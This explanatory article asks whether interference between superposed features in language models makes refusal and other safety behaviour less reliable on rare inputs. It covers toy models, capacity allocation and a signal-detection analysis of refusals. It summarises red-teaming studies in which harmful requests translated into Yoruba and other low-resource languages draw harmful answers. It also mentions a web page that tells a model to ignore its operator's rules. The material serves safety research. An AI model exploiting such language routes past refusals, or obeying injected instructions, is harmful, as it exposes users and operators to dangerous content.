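# Does interference between features make AI safety behaviour less reliable on rare inputs?

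## Features, interference, rarity and safety behaviour

Companies train large language models to refuse harmful requests, answer truthfully and follow instructions. This safety behaviour tends to be less reliable on unusual inputs. One proposed explanation is that concepts overlap inside the network. A network represents more concepts than its internal space has dimensions, so reading one concept also picks up traces of others. If the overlap is worst for concepts that were rare in training, then refusal, honesty and instruction-following should fail first on inputs that involve those concepts. Finding that they do would not be enough to show that overlap is the cause.

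In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) tested models in Yoruba, which has around 42 million speakers in Nigeria, Benin and Togo. They assembled 400 English requests that openly state a harmful purpose and translated them with Google Translate. A native linguist then corrected the translations, under instructions to keep the harmful intent. The paper's opening example is a request that gets a safe reply in English and a harmful one in Yoruba.

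The request means the same thing in both languages, so the difference arises in how the model processes it. The model might understand enough Yoruba to answer but too little to detect the harm. It might detect the harm too weakly to trigger a refusal, or detect it clearly but not have learned to refuse when the harm is expressed in Yoruba. Or, as the interference hypothesis proposes, other properties of the Yoruba text might disrupt how the network represents harm. Any of these failures could produce the same harmful reply.

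### Concepts as directions

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, every token (a word or part of a word) has a list of numbers called an activation vector, which later layers use in their calculations. The length of this list is its number of dimensions. Llama 3 8B, a fairly small model from Meta, uses vectors with 4,096 dimensions, and each can be pictured as an arrow in a space with 4,096 axes.

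A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as being in French, mentioning a dog or asking for something harmful. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) treat each feature as a direction in activation space. Similarly, subtracting the word vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", as if gender and royalty were separate directions. Each active feature adds a step along its direction, so when two or more features are active on the same input (co-activation), the activation vector is the sum of their steps. Signal strength is the size of the step for the feature that a later layer should read.

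This picture is an approximation. Elhage and colleagues offer three working definitions of a feature without committing to any of them. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also notes that trained language models represent some quantities along curves instead of straight lines.

If every feature needed a direction at right angles to all the others, 4,096 dimensions could hold only 4,096 features. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that Llama 3 8B has to choose each next token from a vocabulary of more than 128,000. If the directions only need to be nearly at right angles, the number that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition, and Elhage and colleagues showed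 that small artificial networks can learn to do it. Superposition is workable because features are sparse, meaning that most are absent from any given input. For example, a text about tax law rarely also involves dogs, French and the Battle of Hastings.

The cost comes when a later part of the network has to recover one feature's value, an operation known as a readout. The simplest readout measures how far the activation vector extends along that feature's direction. If all directions have length one, the formula that Stevinson and colleagues give comes to this for feature 1:

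reading of feature 1 = a₁ + a₂(v₁·v₂) + a₃(v₁·v₃) + …

Here a₁ is the signal strength of feature 1, and the terms after it are interference from the other features, whose strengths are a₂, a₃ and so on. The dot product v₁·v₂ measures the overlap between the directions of features 1 and 2. It is 0 if they are at right angles, 1 if they coincide and −1 if they point opposite ways.

Some authors use "interference" to mean the overlap itself. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), two features interfere whenever their directions are not at right angles. Overlap should be distinguished from the disturbance it causes, because the overlap is present whatever the input, while the disturbance occurs only on inputs where an overlapping feature is active.

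In an example from Shi and colleagues, three feature directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so the overlap between any two is −½. If feature 1 is active at strength 1 and the others are inactive, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½. Networks commonly pass such readings through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The readings are then 1, 0 and 0, which is correct, so two dimensions can hold three features without error when only one is active. If features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, each reads ½ instead of 1. If all three are equally active, they cancel and the activation vector is zero, the same as for an input with no features, so no readout can tell those two inputs apart.

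### Three kinds of rare input

An input can be rare because it contains a seldom-seen feature, as with a question about an obscure pesticide or almost anything in a low-resource language, one with very little text in the training data. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, count a language as low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Yoruba, Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer and Sinhala all fall below that threshold. The number of speakers is a poor guide to how well-resourced a language is. Tajik has roughly eight times as many speakers as Bashkir, yet Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, lists both in the second-lowest of six classes of language resources.

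An input can also be rare because it combines common features that seldom occur together. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) calls the parts atoms and the combinations compounds. For example, a system might be trained on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", then tested on "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?", which is a new compound of familiar atoms. Common features can easily form rare combinations. If three features each occur in one text out of a hundred, independently of one another, all three occur together in one text out of a million. Real features are not independent, and some pairs of common ones almost never occur together.

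Researchers disagree about how to measure this kind of rarity. Keysers and colleagues use "compound divergence", which measures how much the combinations in the training and test data differ, while keeping the difference in atoms (the basic elements being combined) close to zero. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) argues that this measure is too vague for general use, because a higher value can mean a harder test in one dataset and broader support from the training set in another.

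Finally, an input can express ordinary content in an unusual string of tokens, as when someone types a common question without vowels or switches between English and Yoruba mid-sentence.

Real test prompts often combine these kinds of rarity. The Yoruba request in the opening case has an unusual surface form and a rare feature (being in Yoruba), and the pairing of that feature with harmful intent is probably even rarer in the safety training data. Some tests also change the framing. *LSR* (Faruna, 2026) counts a failure when a model refuses a request in English but answers its Yoruba counterpart. However, the English requests are blunt, while the Yoruba ones place the same aim in a cultural setting, such as a scene with an Oba, a traditional ruler. A failure on such a pair could come from the language, the framing, or the two combined.

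### What counts as a failure

Faruna scores refusal by searching the reply for phrases such as "cannot assist", and also treats replies under 20 words as likely refusals. A longer reply that declines in Yoruba, without any of the English phrases, counts as compliance. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translate replies back into English and pass them to WildGuard, a model that classifies such exchanges. They also use a refusal score that needs only the start of the reply. It is the logarithm of the total probability the model gives to opening tokens typical of a refusal, like "Sorry", minus the logarithm of the total probability it gives to all other opening tokens. Aziz and colleagues have another language model judge the whole reply, and a reply that supplies substantive content counts as an answer however many warnings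 surround it.

Some replies also neither refuse nor answer the prompt. For example, a model that understands little Yoruba may just repeat it. Ivanova defines compliance as one minus the refusal rate, so a repeated prompt counts as compliance unless the classifier wrongly labels it a refusal. Anyanwu and colleagues use an attack success rate, the share of all prompts that produce harmful content, so the same reply counts as safe. To distinguish incomprehension from safety, they had two native speakers per language score every reply in their evaluation sample separately for harm, helpfulness and comprehension.

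Honesty is harder to measure. Strictly, a model is honest if its statements match what it represents as true, so an honest model can be wrong. In practice, evaluators mostly ask questions with known answers and sort the replies into correct, incorrect and "I don't know", which measures knowledge and honesty together. To separate them, an evaluator has to show that the model gives the right answer in one setting and a false one in another, for instance after the user hints at the answer they want.

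Instruction-following is easiest to score when a program can check the result, such as whether the reply has fewer than 100 words or contains no commas. The score is the share of instructions the model met or, more strictly, the share of prompts on which it met every instruction. Other instructions need a human or a judge model to score them. Instruction-following is most closely connected to safety when instructions conflict, for example when a web page the model is reading contains an instruction to ignore its operator's rules.

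A missed refusal is an answer to a harmful request, and a false refusal is a refusal of a harmless one. Either rate alone is misleading, since a model that refuses everything has no missed refusals. Aziz and colleagues therefore subtract the refusal rate on harmless prompts from the rate on harmful ones and call the difference selectivity. Yoruba is an awkward test case because they found unusually many false refusals there as well.

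Researchers also score a model's activations before it replies. They average the activation vectors over many harmful prompts and subtract the average over many harmless ones. The result is a harmfulness direction, along which the two kinds of request separate. A new prompt's harmfulness score is how far its activations extend along this direction. A refusal direction is one whose strength controls whether the model refuses. Wang and colleagues compute candidates by the same subtraction across layers and token positions, then keep the one whose removal from the activations lowers the refusal score the most. This intervention is needed to identify a refusal direction because the averaging shows only that harmful and harmless prompts differ.

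The AUC, the usual summary of how well a score separates two groups, is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If three harmful prompts score 5, 4 and 2, and three harmless ones score 3, 1 and 0, the harmful prompt scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. A model that refuses above 3.5 would miss one harmful request and make no false refusals. If a weaker signal lowered all six scores by 3, the ranking and therefore the AUC would not change, but the model would miss all three harmful requests at the same threshold. So the AUC can be high for Yoruba prompts even if the model hardly ever refuses in Yoruba.

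### The chain of claims

In these terms, the hypothesis is a chain of four claims. "Room" in these claims means capacity, which is the share of a dimension that a feature has to itself, from 0 to 1. Each feature in the 120-degree example has a capacity of ⅔.

1. Features that are rare in training get less room.
2. Less room means more error when the network reads a feature.
3. Safety decisions depend on such readings.
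4. Safety behaviour therefore fails first on rare inputs.

Each claim can be true without the next. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, comes close to the first claim by describing rare features as natural candidates for superposition. But a network can still read a crowded feature accurately. In the 120-degree example, no feature has a full dimension, yet each reads perfectly when it is active alone. Networks can also learn a negative offset that removes small spurious readings, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) notes that this works as long as the total interference stays bounded. Overlap can even help when features tend to occur together, since according to *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), a network can arrange them so that each one's spillover supports the reading of the other.

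Even if the readings of rare features are noisy, the noise may fall on features that no safety decision uses. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that frequent or safety-critical features may need cleaner directions. If harmfulness has a cleaner direction, refusal would still work when the feature for a rare poison shares a direction with a dozen unrelated features, provided the network connects the poison with harm. Shi and colleagues make the related point that recovering a feature from the activations does not establish that the network uses it.

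A safety decision based on a noisy reading can still be correct. An error changes the decision only if it moves the reading across the threshold. The error can raise the reading as easily as lower it, and a higher reading makes the model refuse more.

The meaning of "rare" also shifts during the argument, from rare features to rare inputs, which include new combinations of common features. These combinations can cause failures through co-activation, even if no feature has too little room because it is rare. Stevinson and colleagues observe that sparsity keeps interference manageable on natural inputs, but that an attacker can activate features in combinations that natural data never produces.

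Safety behaviour could also be less reliable on rare inputs without interference. A model whose safety training included no refusals in Yoruba might answer harmful requests in Yoruba even if its feature directions were all at right angles and so did not interfere. Behavioural tests can show that safety is worse on rare inputs, and experiments on activations can show that interference causes errors on unfamiliar ones. Showing that interference explains the missed refusals requires reducing it without changing comprehension or signal strength, then checking whether the refusals return.

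## How training divides limited space between common and rare features

The first claim in the argument, that features get less room if they are rare in training, comes from toy models, networks small enough for researchers to inspect completely. Nobody has a full list of the features in a language model, but in a toy model researchers choose the features, set how often each one occurs and how much it counts, and then look at the directions that training produces.

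### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compress a list of feature values into fewer numbers and then recover the original list. An input x has n feature values. Each is zero with a probability called the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network multiplies x by a table of weights, W, to get a hidden vector h with m dimensions, where m is smaller than n:

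h = Wx

Column i of W, written wᵢ, is the direction of feature i. To read the features back, the network takes the dot product of h with each direction, adds an offset b for each feature and applies a ReLU:

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Training adjusts W and b to make x′ match x. The quantity it minimises, the loss, is the squared error on each feature multiplied by that feature's importance Iᵢ, summed over the features and averaged over many inputs:

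loss = average of Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

How training divides the space depends heavily on sparsity. In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues gave a network two dimensions for five features of differing importance. When every feature was always active, the two most important features got a dimension each and the other three were left out. At 80% sparsity, the network stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, and still left out the least important. At 90% sparsity, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

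The reason is easiest to see on inputs with a single active feature. The active feature can read too low, or an inactive one can read above zero because its direction overlaps with the active one. As in the 120-degree example, the ReLU removes the second error if the overlap is negative, so an opposite pair causes no error until both features are active. In the pentagon, each direction also has a positive overlap of about 0.31 with each of its two neighbours. A slightly negative offset removes part of the resulting false readings. It also weakens the true reading, so training lengthens the directions to compensate. Without the ReLU, these corrections don't work, and the network keeps only the m most important features.

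Elhage and colleagues then varied the frequency of one feature in a pentagon of five equally important features, each initially active in 5% of inputs. When they made that feature more frequent, the other four moved away from it. When they made it rarer, the others moved closer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best arrangement changed abruptly. The four common features formed two opposite pairs, and the network no longer represented the rare one. Training often settled on a worse arrangement, so the researchers fitted each model several times and kept the version with the lowest loss. This is the clearest demonstration of the first claim, although it involves only five features.

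### How much room each feature gets

Capacity puts a number on "room". Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define it for feature i as

Cᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)²

The sum runs over all features, including i itself. If wᵢ is at right angles to every other direction, only its own term is nonzero and the capacity is 1. In an opposite pair, the sum has two equal terms, so each feature has a capacity of ½. Five features at the corners of a regular pentagon each have a capacity of ⅖.

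Scherlis and colleagues proved that the feature capacities in a layer cannot add up to more than its number of dimensions. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) reports that the capacities in toy networks added up to nearly this limit across 3,200 training runs. In a layer at this limit, one feature can gain capacity only if others lose it.

Scherlis and colleagues explain how capacity is divided by comparing how much the loss would fall if each feature had slightly more of it. If the loss would fall more for one feature than for another, moving capacity from the second to the first lowers the total loss. At the optimum, slightly more capacity would therefore reduce the loss equally for all features that share dimensions. A feature gets a whole dimension if the reduction would still be larger than this shared value once it has one, and it gets no capacity if the reduction would be smaller even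 when it has none.

They solved this exactly for a toy network that squares its activations. The answer depends on the features' kurtosis, k, which measures how far their variation comes from occasional large values. For a feature that is +1 or −1 equally often in a share p of inputs and zero otherwise, k is 1/p, so sparser features have higher kurtosis. If k is above 3, a feature of importance vᵢ gets

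Cᵢ = ((k − 1)/(k − 3)) · vᵢ/λ − 2/(k − 3)

with anything below 0 counting as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. The constant λ takes whatever value makes the capacities add up to the number of dimensions. Take k = 13, which corresponds to features active in one input out of 13. The formula becomes 1.2vᵢ/λ − 0.2. A feature with importance λ gets a full dimension, one half as important gets 0.4 of a dimension, and one a sixth as important gets none. When k is 3 or less, no sharing occurs and each feature gets a full dimension or nothing.

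All features have the same kurtosis in this solution, so it doesn't isolate the effect of frequency. But Scherlis and colleagues say that, in general, training allocates space according to how much a feature matters to the loss, which depends on both its importance and its sparsity. Because the loss is an average over inputs, ignoring a feature that occurs a hundredth as often as another adds a hundredth as much to the loss, unless each error on it counts for more.

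### A common and a rare feature in one dimension

Suppose feature A occurs in 20% of inputs and feature B in 0.1%, independently of each other. Each is either absent (0) or present (1). They are equally important and share one hidden dimension. The network can represent A as +1 and B as −1, so that a positive hidden value indicates A and a negative one indicates B. If both are present, the two values cancel and the network detects neither.

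| Features present | Inputs per million | Hidden value | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 799,200 | 0 | Neither (correct) |
| A only | 199,800 | +1 | A (correct) |
| B only | 800 | −1 | B (correct) |
| A and B | 200 | 0 | Neither (both missed) |

Sharing produces two errors whenever both features are present, so its average error is 2 × 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.0004. Dropping B gives an average error of 0.001, because the network then misses B every time it occurs. Dropping A gives an average error of 0.2. Training favours sharing because it has the lowest average error.

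Shi and colleagues consider two features with the same frequency p, where sharing a dimension adds 2p² to the loss and dropping one feature adds p. If the frequencies differ, sharing adds 2 × (frequency of A) × (frequency of B), and dropping B adds the frequency of B. Sharing therefore gives the lower loss whenever A occurs in less than half of all inputs, however rare B is. In the pentagon, a rare feature was dropped because it left less room for the other four, but here B uses the negative half of the dimension, which A leaves empty.

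Both features are missed on the same 200 inputs. That is 0.1% of A's 200,000 appearances but 20% of B's 1,000. Each feature's failure rate equals the share of its appearances in which the other is also present, so the rate is much higher for the rare feature.

This asymmetry is the core of the interference hypothesis, and it does not require the rare feature to have less capacity. A rare feature can fail 200 times as often as a common one with the same capacity, as A and B show with ½ each. The first claim in the chain is therefore slightly stronger than the hypothesis needs.

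If the two features differ in strength, the network misses the weaker one and detects the stronger one at reduced strength. With B at 1 and A at 0.3, the hidden value is −0.7, so the network still detects B. The failures therefore depend on how strong the features are as well as on which ones occur together.

Adding more features can make the rare ones less reliable. Suppose four features occur in 20%, 10%, 1% and 0.1% of inputs, and the network stores them as two opposite pairs. Pairing the two common features with each other and the two rare ones with each other gives a loss of about 0.04. Pairing the most common with the rarest, and the middle two with each other, gives a loss of 0.0024. The lower-loss arrangement puts the rarest feature opposite the most common one, so the rarest feature fails in a fifth of the inputs where it appears.

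This arithmetic doesn't account for harm. Suppose A marks text with bullet points and B marks a request for a nerve agent. Missing B could be disastrous, but each miss adds as much to the loss as a miss of A. B would take the whole dimension only if an error on B counted about 1,000 times as much as an error on A. The first stage of a language model's training has no such weighting because it scores every token prediction in the same way. Later safety training does add weight, but only to the kinds of request its examples cover.

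Harmfulness in general may be more likely than B to get a full dimension, because it bears on every request the AI should refuse. In the model of Scherlis and colleagues, a feature gets a full dimension once its importance exceeds that of the others by a factor of roughly the ratio of features to dimensions. With 40,000 features in 4,000 dimensions, it would have to be about ten times as important as the others.

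### Thousands of features with unequal frequencies

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) extends the toy model to as many as 10,240 features and removes the importance weights, so features differ only in frequency. In the main experiments, the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α. If α is 1, the hundredth most common feature is a hundred times rarer than the first. Word frequencies in natural language roughly follow this pattern.

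The researchers controlled the degree of superposition through weight decay, a training setting that shrinks all weights slightly at each step. Strong decay produced weak superposition, in which the network stores only the most frequent features, about as many as it has dimensions, and leaves out the rest. The loss then comes almost entirely from the missing features. Replacing the decay with a rule that pulls each feature's vector towards length one produced strong superposition, in which the network stored every feature, with overlaps. If many vectors spread out evenly in m dimensions, their average squared overlap is about 1/m. The loss was also roughly proportional to 1/m, so doubling the number of dimensions roughly halved it.

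Even under strong superposition, features did not share the space equally. The most frequent ones had directions longer than one and squared overlaps of about 1/m in m dimensions, close to the theoretical minimum. In theory, at most about m²/2 directions can be this evenly separated, and the number of features in this group was close to that limit. With 1,000 features in 30 dimensions, for example, it was roughly 450. The rest had shorter directions and larger overlaps. In some runs their average squared overlap was near 1, so the directions almost coincided, and increasing the width barely reduced it. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues call this division into two groups an oversimplification and suggest that a feature's share of space probably shrinks gradually as its frequency falls.

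Networks lower their overall loss by treating common and rare features unequally. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) makes feature frequencies more unequal while holding the average number of active features fixed. The loss falls because the network adapts the directions it uses to represent features to the inequality.

To compare the theory with real systems, Liu and colleagues examined four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and used its row in the output head as its direction. The output head is the table of weights that turns the final activation vector into a score for every next token. Every token's direction had substantial length, which is consistent with strong superposition. The average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m, but the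 data were noisy, so the researchers did not fit a line. The part of the loss that depends on width fell as 1/m to the power 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted power of 1.

These tests support the link between width and overlap. They do not show whether the frequency effect occurs in language models, because Liu and colleagues averaged the overlaps over all pairs of tokens and did not compare common tokens with rare ones. Shi and colleagues add that the analysis covers only the output head, not the intermediate layers.

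The averages are weak evidence against severe crowding of rare tokens. Most tokens in a vocabulary are rare, and the average weights every pair equally, so it mainly reflects pairs of rare tokens. If the directions of rare tokens nearly coincided, as in the worst toy runs, the average should not have fallen so steadily as width increased.

A possible reason, according to the theory, is that Llama 3 8B has room for about 8.4 million well-separated directions (m²/2), far more than the number of tokens in its vocabulary. Crowding like that in the toy runs would require many more features than this. A language model may well have that many, since it represents concepts as well as tokens, but nobody has counted them.

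### Which features occur together

Neighbouring features interfere with a rare feature only when they are active at the same time as it is. Two independent features that each occur in 0.1% of inputs occur together in one input in a million. If they share a dimension as an opposite pair, each fails in 0.1% of the inputs where it occurs, so both are as reliable as A was. Rarity alone therefore causes few failures, and the 20% failure rate comes from pairing a rare feature with a common one.

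The toy results disagree about which features end up near a rare one. In the four-feature example, the lowest-loss arrangement put the rare feature opposite the most common one. Liu and colleagues instead propose that the network packs rare features together in a narrow region, away from the frequent ones. Rare features would seldom be active at the same time, but their directions would be similar, and a positive overlap causes errors even when only one feature is active. For example, the network might detect an obscure pesticide but also register an obscure dye, and could confuse the two. That would make a safety decision less reliable if it depended on telling them apart, but might not if it only needed some sign of a toxic chemical.

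Real features are also correlated, and this affects how training arranges them. When Elhage and colleagues made certain features always occur together, the network placed them at right angles where it could, which prevented interference between them. With ten dimensions and two groups of ten such features, the features within each group were nearly at right angles to one another. When there were too few dimensions for this, the network put correlated features side by side or merged them into one. Features that never occurred together ended up in opposite directions.

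That last arrangement is harmless on ordinary inputs but as bad as possible on an input that combines the two features for the first time, because they cancel. Training creates little pressure to separate two such features, however common each is, because their overlap barely increases the loss if they almost never occur together.

Interference can also be useful when features are correlated. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* trained the same kind of network on real text, with each input recording which of 10,000 frequent words appeared in a Wikipedia passage. "December" and "Christmas" had overlapping directions, so the presence of one raised the reading of the other. When all twelve months appeared in a passage, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancelled, which prevented a false reading.

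The clearest case is "Beatles", a word too infrequent to get a nearly independent direction. When it was the only word in the input, the network recovered almost none of its value. In real passages, alongside the words that usually accompany it, the network recovered more than half of the variation in that value. Other words improved the recovery in 81% of passages containing "Beatles". The offset and the ReLU suppressed false readings when similar words appeared without it.

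Frequency still mattered in these networks. In one with 800 dimensions, a simple linear readout could recover the 522 most frequent words, while 4,073 others needed the ReLU to filter out interference. But the "Beatles" result suggests that interference may help make a rare feature readable when it appears with the features that usually accompany it. The same feature loses that help among unfamiliar features, and according to the paper, interference lines up imperfectly with the signal when the correlations in an input differ from those in training. On this account, the vulnerable inputs are unusual combinations, such as a rare word in an odd setting, rather than all inputs that contain a rare word.

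### Measurements in language models

The closest thing to a direct measurement comes from a study of facts. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied relations such as the one between a country and its capital. For each relation, they looked for a single linear map that turns the model's internal representation of the subject ("France") into that of the answer ("Paris"). They tested the map by editing the subject's representation and checking whether the model then gave a different answer they had chosen, for example that Miles Davis played the guitar.

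They also counted how often each subject and answer appeared together in the training data of the models, OLMo and GPT-J, which is public. The success rate of the edits correlated strongly with these counts (r = 0.82). It was consistently above 90% once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times on average for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. Merullo and colleagues could also use measurements of the linear maps to estimate how often an answer occurred in the training text, to within a factor of ten, about 70% of the time.

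Frequency clearly affects representation in real language models, but it is less clear whether it does so through crowding. The thresholds are numbers of exposures, and they held at every stage of training. The mix of text stays roughly the same throughout training, so a relation that forms a linear map late has not become more common relative to others, but the model has had more time to learn it. That looks more like slow learning than a shortage of room. The higher threshold for the smaller model fits a shortage of room better, but Merullo and colleagues caution against drawing conclusions from three models.

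A model can also answer well when the linear map is poor. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average. With a few examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B still named the right constellation 84% of the time, but the edits worked only 44% of the time. The model evidently had the information in some form that one linear map could not capture.

Studies of individual neurons suggest that rare tokens can draw on resources that common tokens do not need, which complicates the idea that rare items simply get less. Jing Liu (2025), in *No Clustering, No Routing*, found that GPT-2 XL and Pythia models use neurons for rare tokens beyond those that suffice for common ones. These neurons are scattered through the network instead of forming a separate module. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) describes the same extra group and finds that it is absent for common tokens. Neither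 result measures capacity, because one neuron can contribute to many feature directions.

Frequent features have longer vectors than rare ones in the toy model of Liu and colleagues, but *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) finds that frequent tokens have shorter input vectors in language models. It also finds that in a Pythia model these vectors settle early in training and move within a tighter region. The difference in length does not refute the toy model's result on overlap, which is a separate quantity.

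*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a result closer to the prediction. Zhou and colleagues (2021) found that in BERT, an older language model, low-frequency words occupy less diverse regions of the space than common words do. The same overview cites Pinto and colleagues (2024), who found that weight decay harms low-frequency tokens most and that the average training loss does not reveal the harm. This is the A and B problem on a larger scale, because errors on rare tokens barely change an average over all tokens.

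*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) starts from the toy account, assuming that features compete for capacity and that their importance falls off as a power law. It uses these assumptions to explain why the share of neurons that recur across separately trained networks shrinks as networks grow. The fit is encouraging, but the paper assumes the importance of each feature rather than measuring it.

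A direct test would compare the overlaps of common and rare features in the middle layers, where the model handles concepts and not just tokens. Researchers usually find such features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activation vectors as combinations of a few directions from a long list. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) shows that this method can also favour common features, because the autoencoder sometimes reduces its error more by describing a common feature in finer detail than by finding a rare one. If a rare feature is missing from the list, it may therefore be crowded in the language model, or the autoencoder may not have found it.

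## How overlap turns into a wrong decision

A crowded feature does no harm until a later layer misreads it and the model acts on the error. How often that happens depends on the readout as well as on the feature directions. In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, a feature has one direction for both writing and reading, but a language model can write a feature along one direction and read it along another. Shi and colleagues split such a reading into three parts. If r is the readout direction for feature i, then

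reading of feature i = (r·wᵢ)aᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (r·wⱼ)aⱼ + r·ξ

Here wⱼ is the direction of feature j and aⱼ is its strength. The first term is the signal. The sum is the cross-talk, the total interference from the other active features. The last term is the residual, where ξ is the part of the activation vector that the features don't account for.

Reading a feature along a direction other than its own can remove cross-talk from features that overlap with it. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, illustrate this with features for "cat" and "happy". Suppose "cat" points along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8), so they overlap by 0.6. A readout along (1, −0.75) gives exactly 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", so it reads "cat" correctly in a text about a happy cat. However, this readout vector is longer, which magnifies random residual noise by a quarter.

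No choice of readout vectors can eliminate cross-talk for every feature once there are more features than dimensions, but overlap between feature directions is still an imperfect guide to cross-talk. Garg and colleagues construct a case where all the feature directions nearly coincide and every feature is still readable. Their construction requires long vectors, because if the feature and readout vectors all have length one, the features must be nearly at right angles.

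A negative offset and a ReLU can remove small cross-talk, as in the toy models, but they can also remove a weak true signal. With an offset of −0.3, a stray reading of 0.2 becomes 0, and so does a true signal of 0.25. No offset can separate a faint trace of harmful intent from cross-talk of the same size, because both give the same reading.

### A worked example of refusal

Suppose a model has 4,096 dimensions and refuses whenever its reading of harmfulness is above 0.5. Without interference, the reading is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. On every input, 100 other features with random directions are also active at strength 1. Two random directions typically overlap by about 1/64 (one divided by the square root of 4,096), and the overlap is as likely to be negative as positive. The 100 contributions to the reading therefore mostly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation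 of 10/64, or 0.156.

This is a simplification, since real features differ in strength, their overlaps are not random, and a refusal probably depends on more than one reading. But it shows how different problems affect the two kinds of error.

| Case | Signal | Standard deviation of cross-talk | Missed refusals | False refusals | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary input | 1 | 0.156 | 0.07% | 0.07% | above 0.999 |
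| Weaker signal | 0.7 | 0.156 | 10% | 0.07% | 0.999 |
| Doubled cross-talk | 1 | 0.313 | 5.5% | 5.5% | 0.988 |
| Both | 0.7 | 0.313 | 26% | 5.5% | 0.94 |

On an ordinary harmful request, the model fails to refuse only if cross-talk pulls the reading down by more than 0.5. A pull that large is 3.2 standard deviations and happens about 0.07% of the time if cross-talk follows a bell curve. With a signal of 0.7, a pull of 0.2 is enough, so the miss rate rises about 150-fold, though the AUC barely changes.

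It's hard to say what causes the 10% of missed refusals in the second row, because either restoring the signal to 1 or removing the cross-talk would recover almost all of them. A signal of 0.7 clears the threshold when there is no cross-talk. If refusals returned when an experiment reduced interference, that would show that interference was necessary for the failures, but not that it had increased on those inputs.

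If the signal falls below the threshold, interference causes refusals instead of preventing them. At a signal of 0.4, the model refuses 26% of harmful requests, and only because cross-talk sometimes pushes the reading above 0.5. Removing the cross-talk would eliminate these refusals.

### Telling more noise from a weaker signal

In the table, more noise raises both missed and false refusals, while a weaker signal raises only missed refusals. So if a model misses more refusals on rare inputs, researchers should also check how often it refuses comparable harmless inputs, to help distinguish the two causes.

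Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, gives a standard way to analyse the two rates. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies it to refusals. If H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F is the share of harmless ones, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.977) is about 2. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains that d′ is the distance between the two groups of readings in units of their spread, and c is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between them.

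In the refusal example, d′ is the signal divided by the standard deviation of the cross-talk. It falls from 6.4 to 4.5 when the signal weakens and to 3.2 when the cross-talk doubles, so we can't identify the cause from a drop in d′ alone. We can distinguish the two using c, which rises from 0 to 0.96 when the signal weakens but stays at 0 when the cross-talk doubles.

That only works if the threshold stays the same. If the signal falls to 0.7 and the threshold falls to 0.35, missed and false refusals both rise to about 1.3%, as they would if the cross-talk had grown. If the signal stays at 1 but the threshold rises to 0.8, missed refusals rise to 10%, as they would with a weaker signal. False refusals also fall from 0.07% to almost zero, but few test sets are large enough to detect that change.

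A model's refusal threshold can change with its input. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* finds that system prompts, the standing instructions an operator gives a model, mainly change its overall tendency to refuse. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that an image with no content can also change this tendency. If a blank image can shift the threshold, an unfamiliar language or an odd format might too, though neither paper shows this.

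The test also fails if the overlaps all have the same sign. Suppose every Yoruba prompt activates a Yoruba feature that always lowers the harmfulness reading by 0.2. Missed refusals rise to 2.7% and false refusals nearly vanish, as if the threshold had risen to 0.7. The interference here acts as a constant shift rather than as noise. This could easily happen in a test of a single language, because the language feature is active on every prompt. So interference can't be ruled out just because missed refusals rise and false refusals don't.

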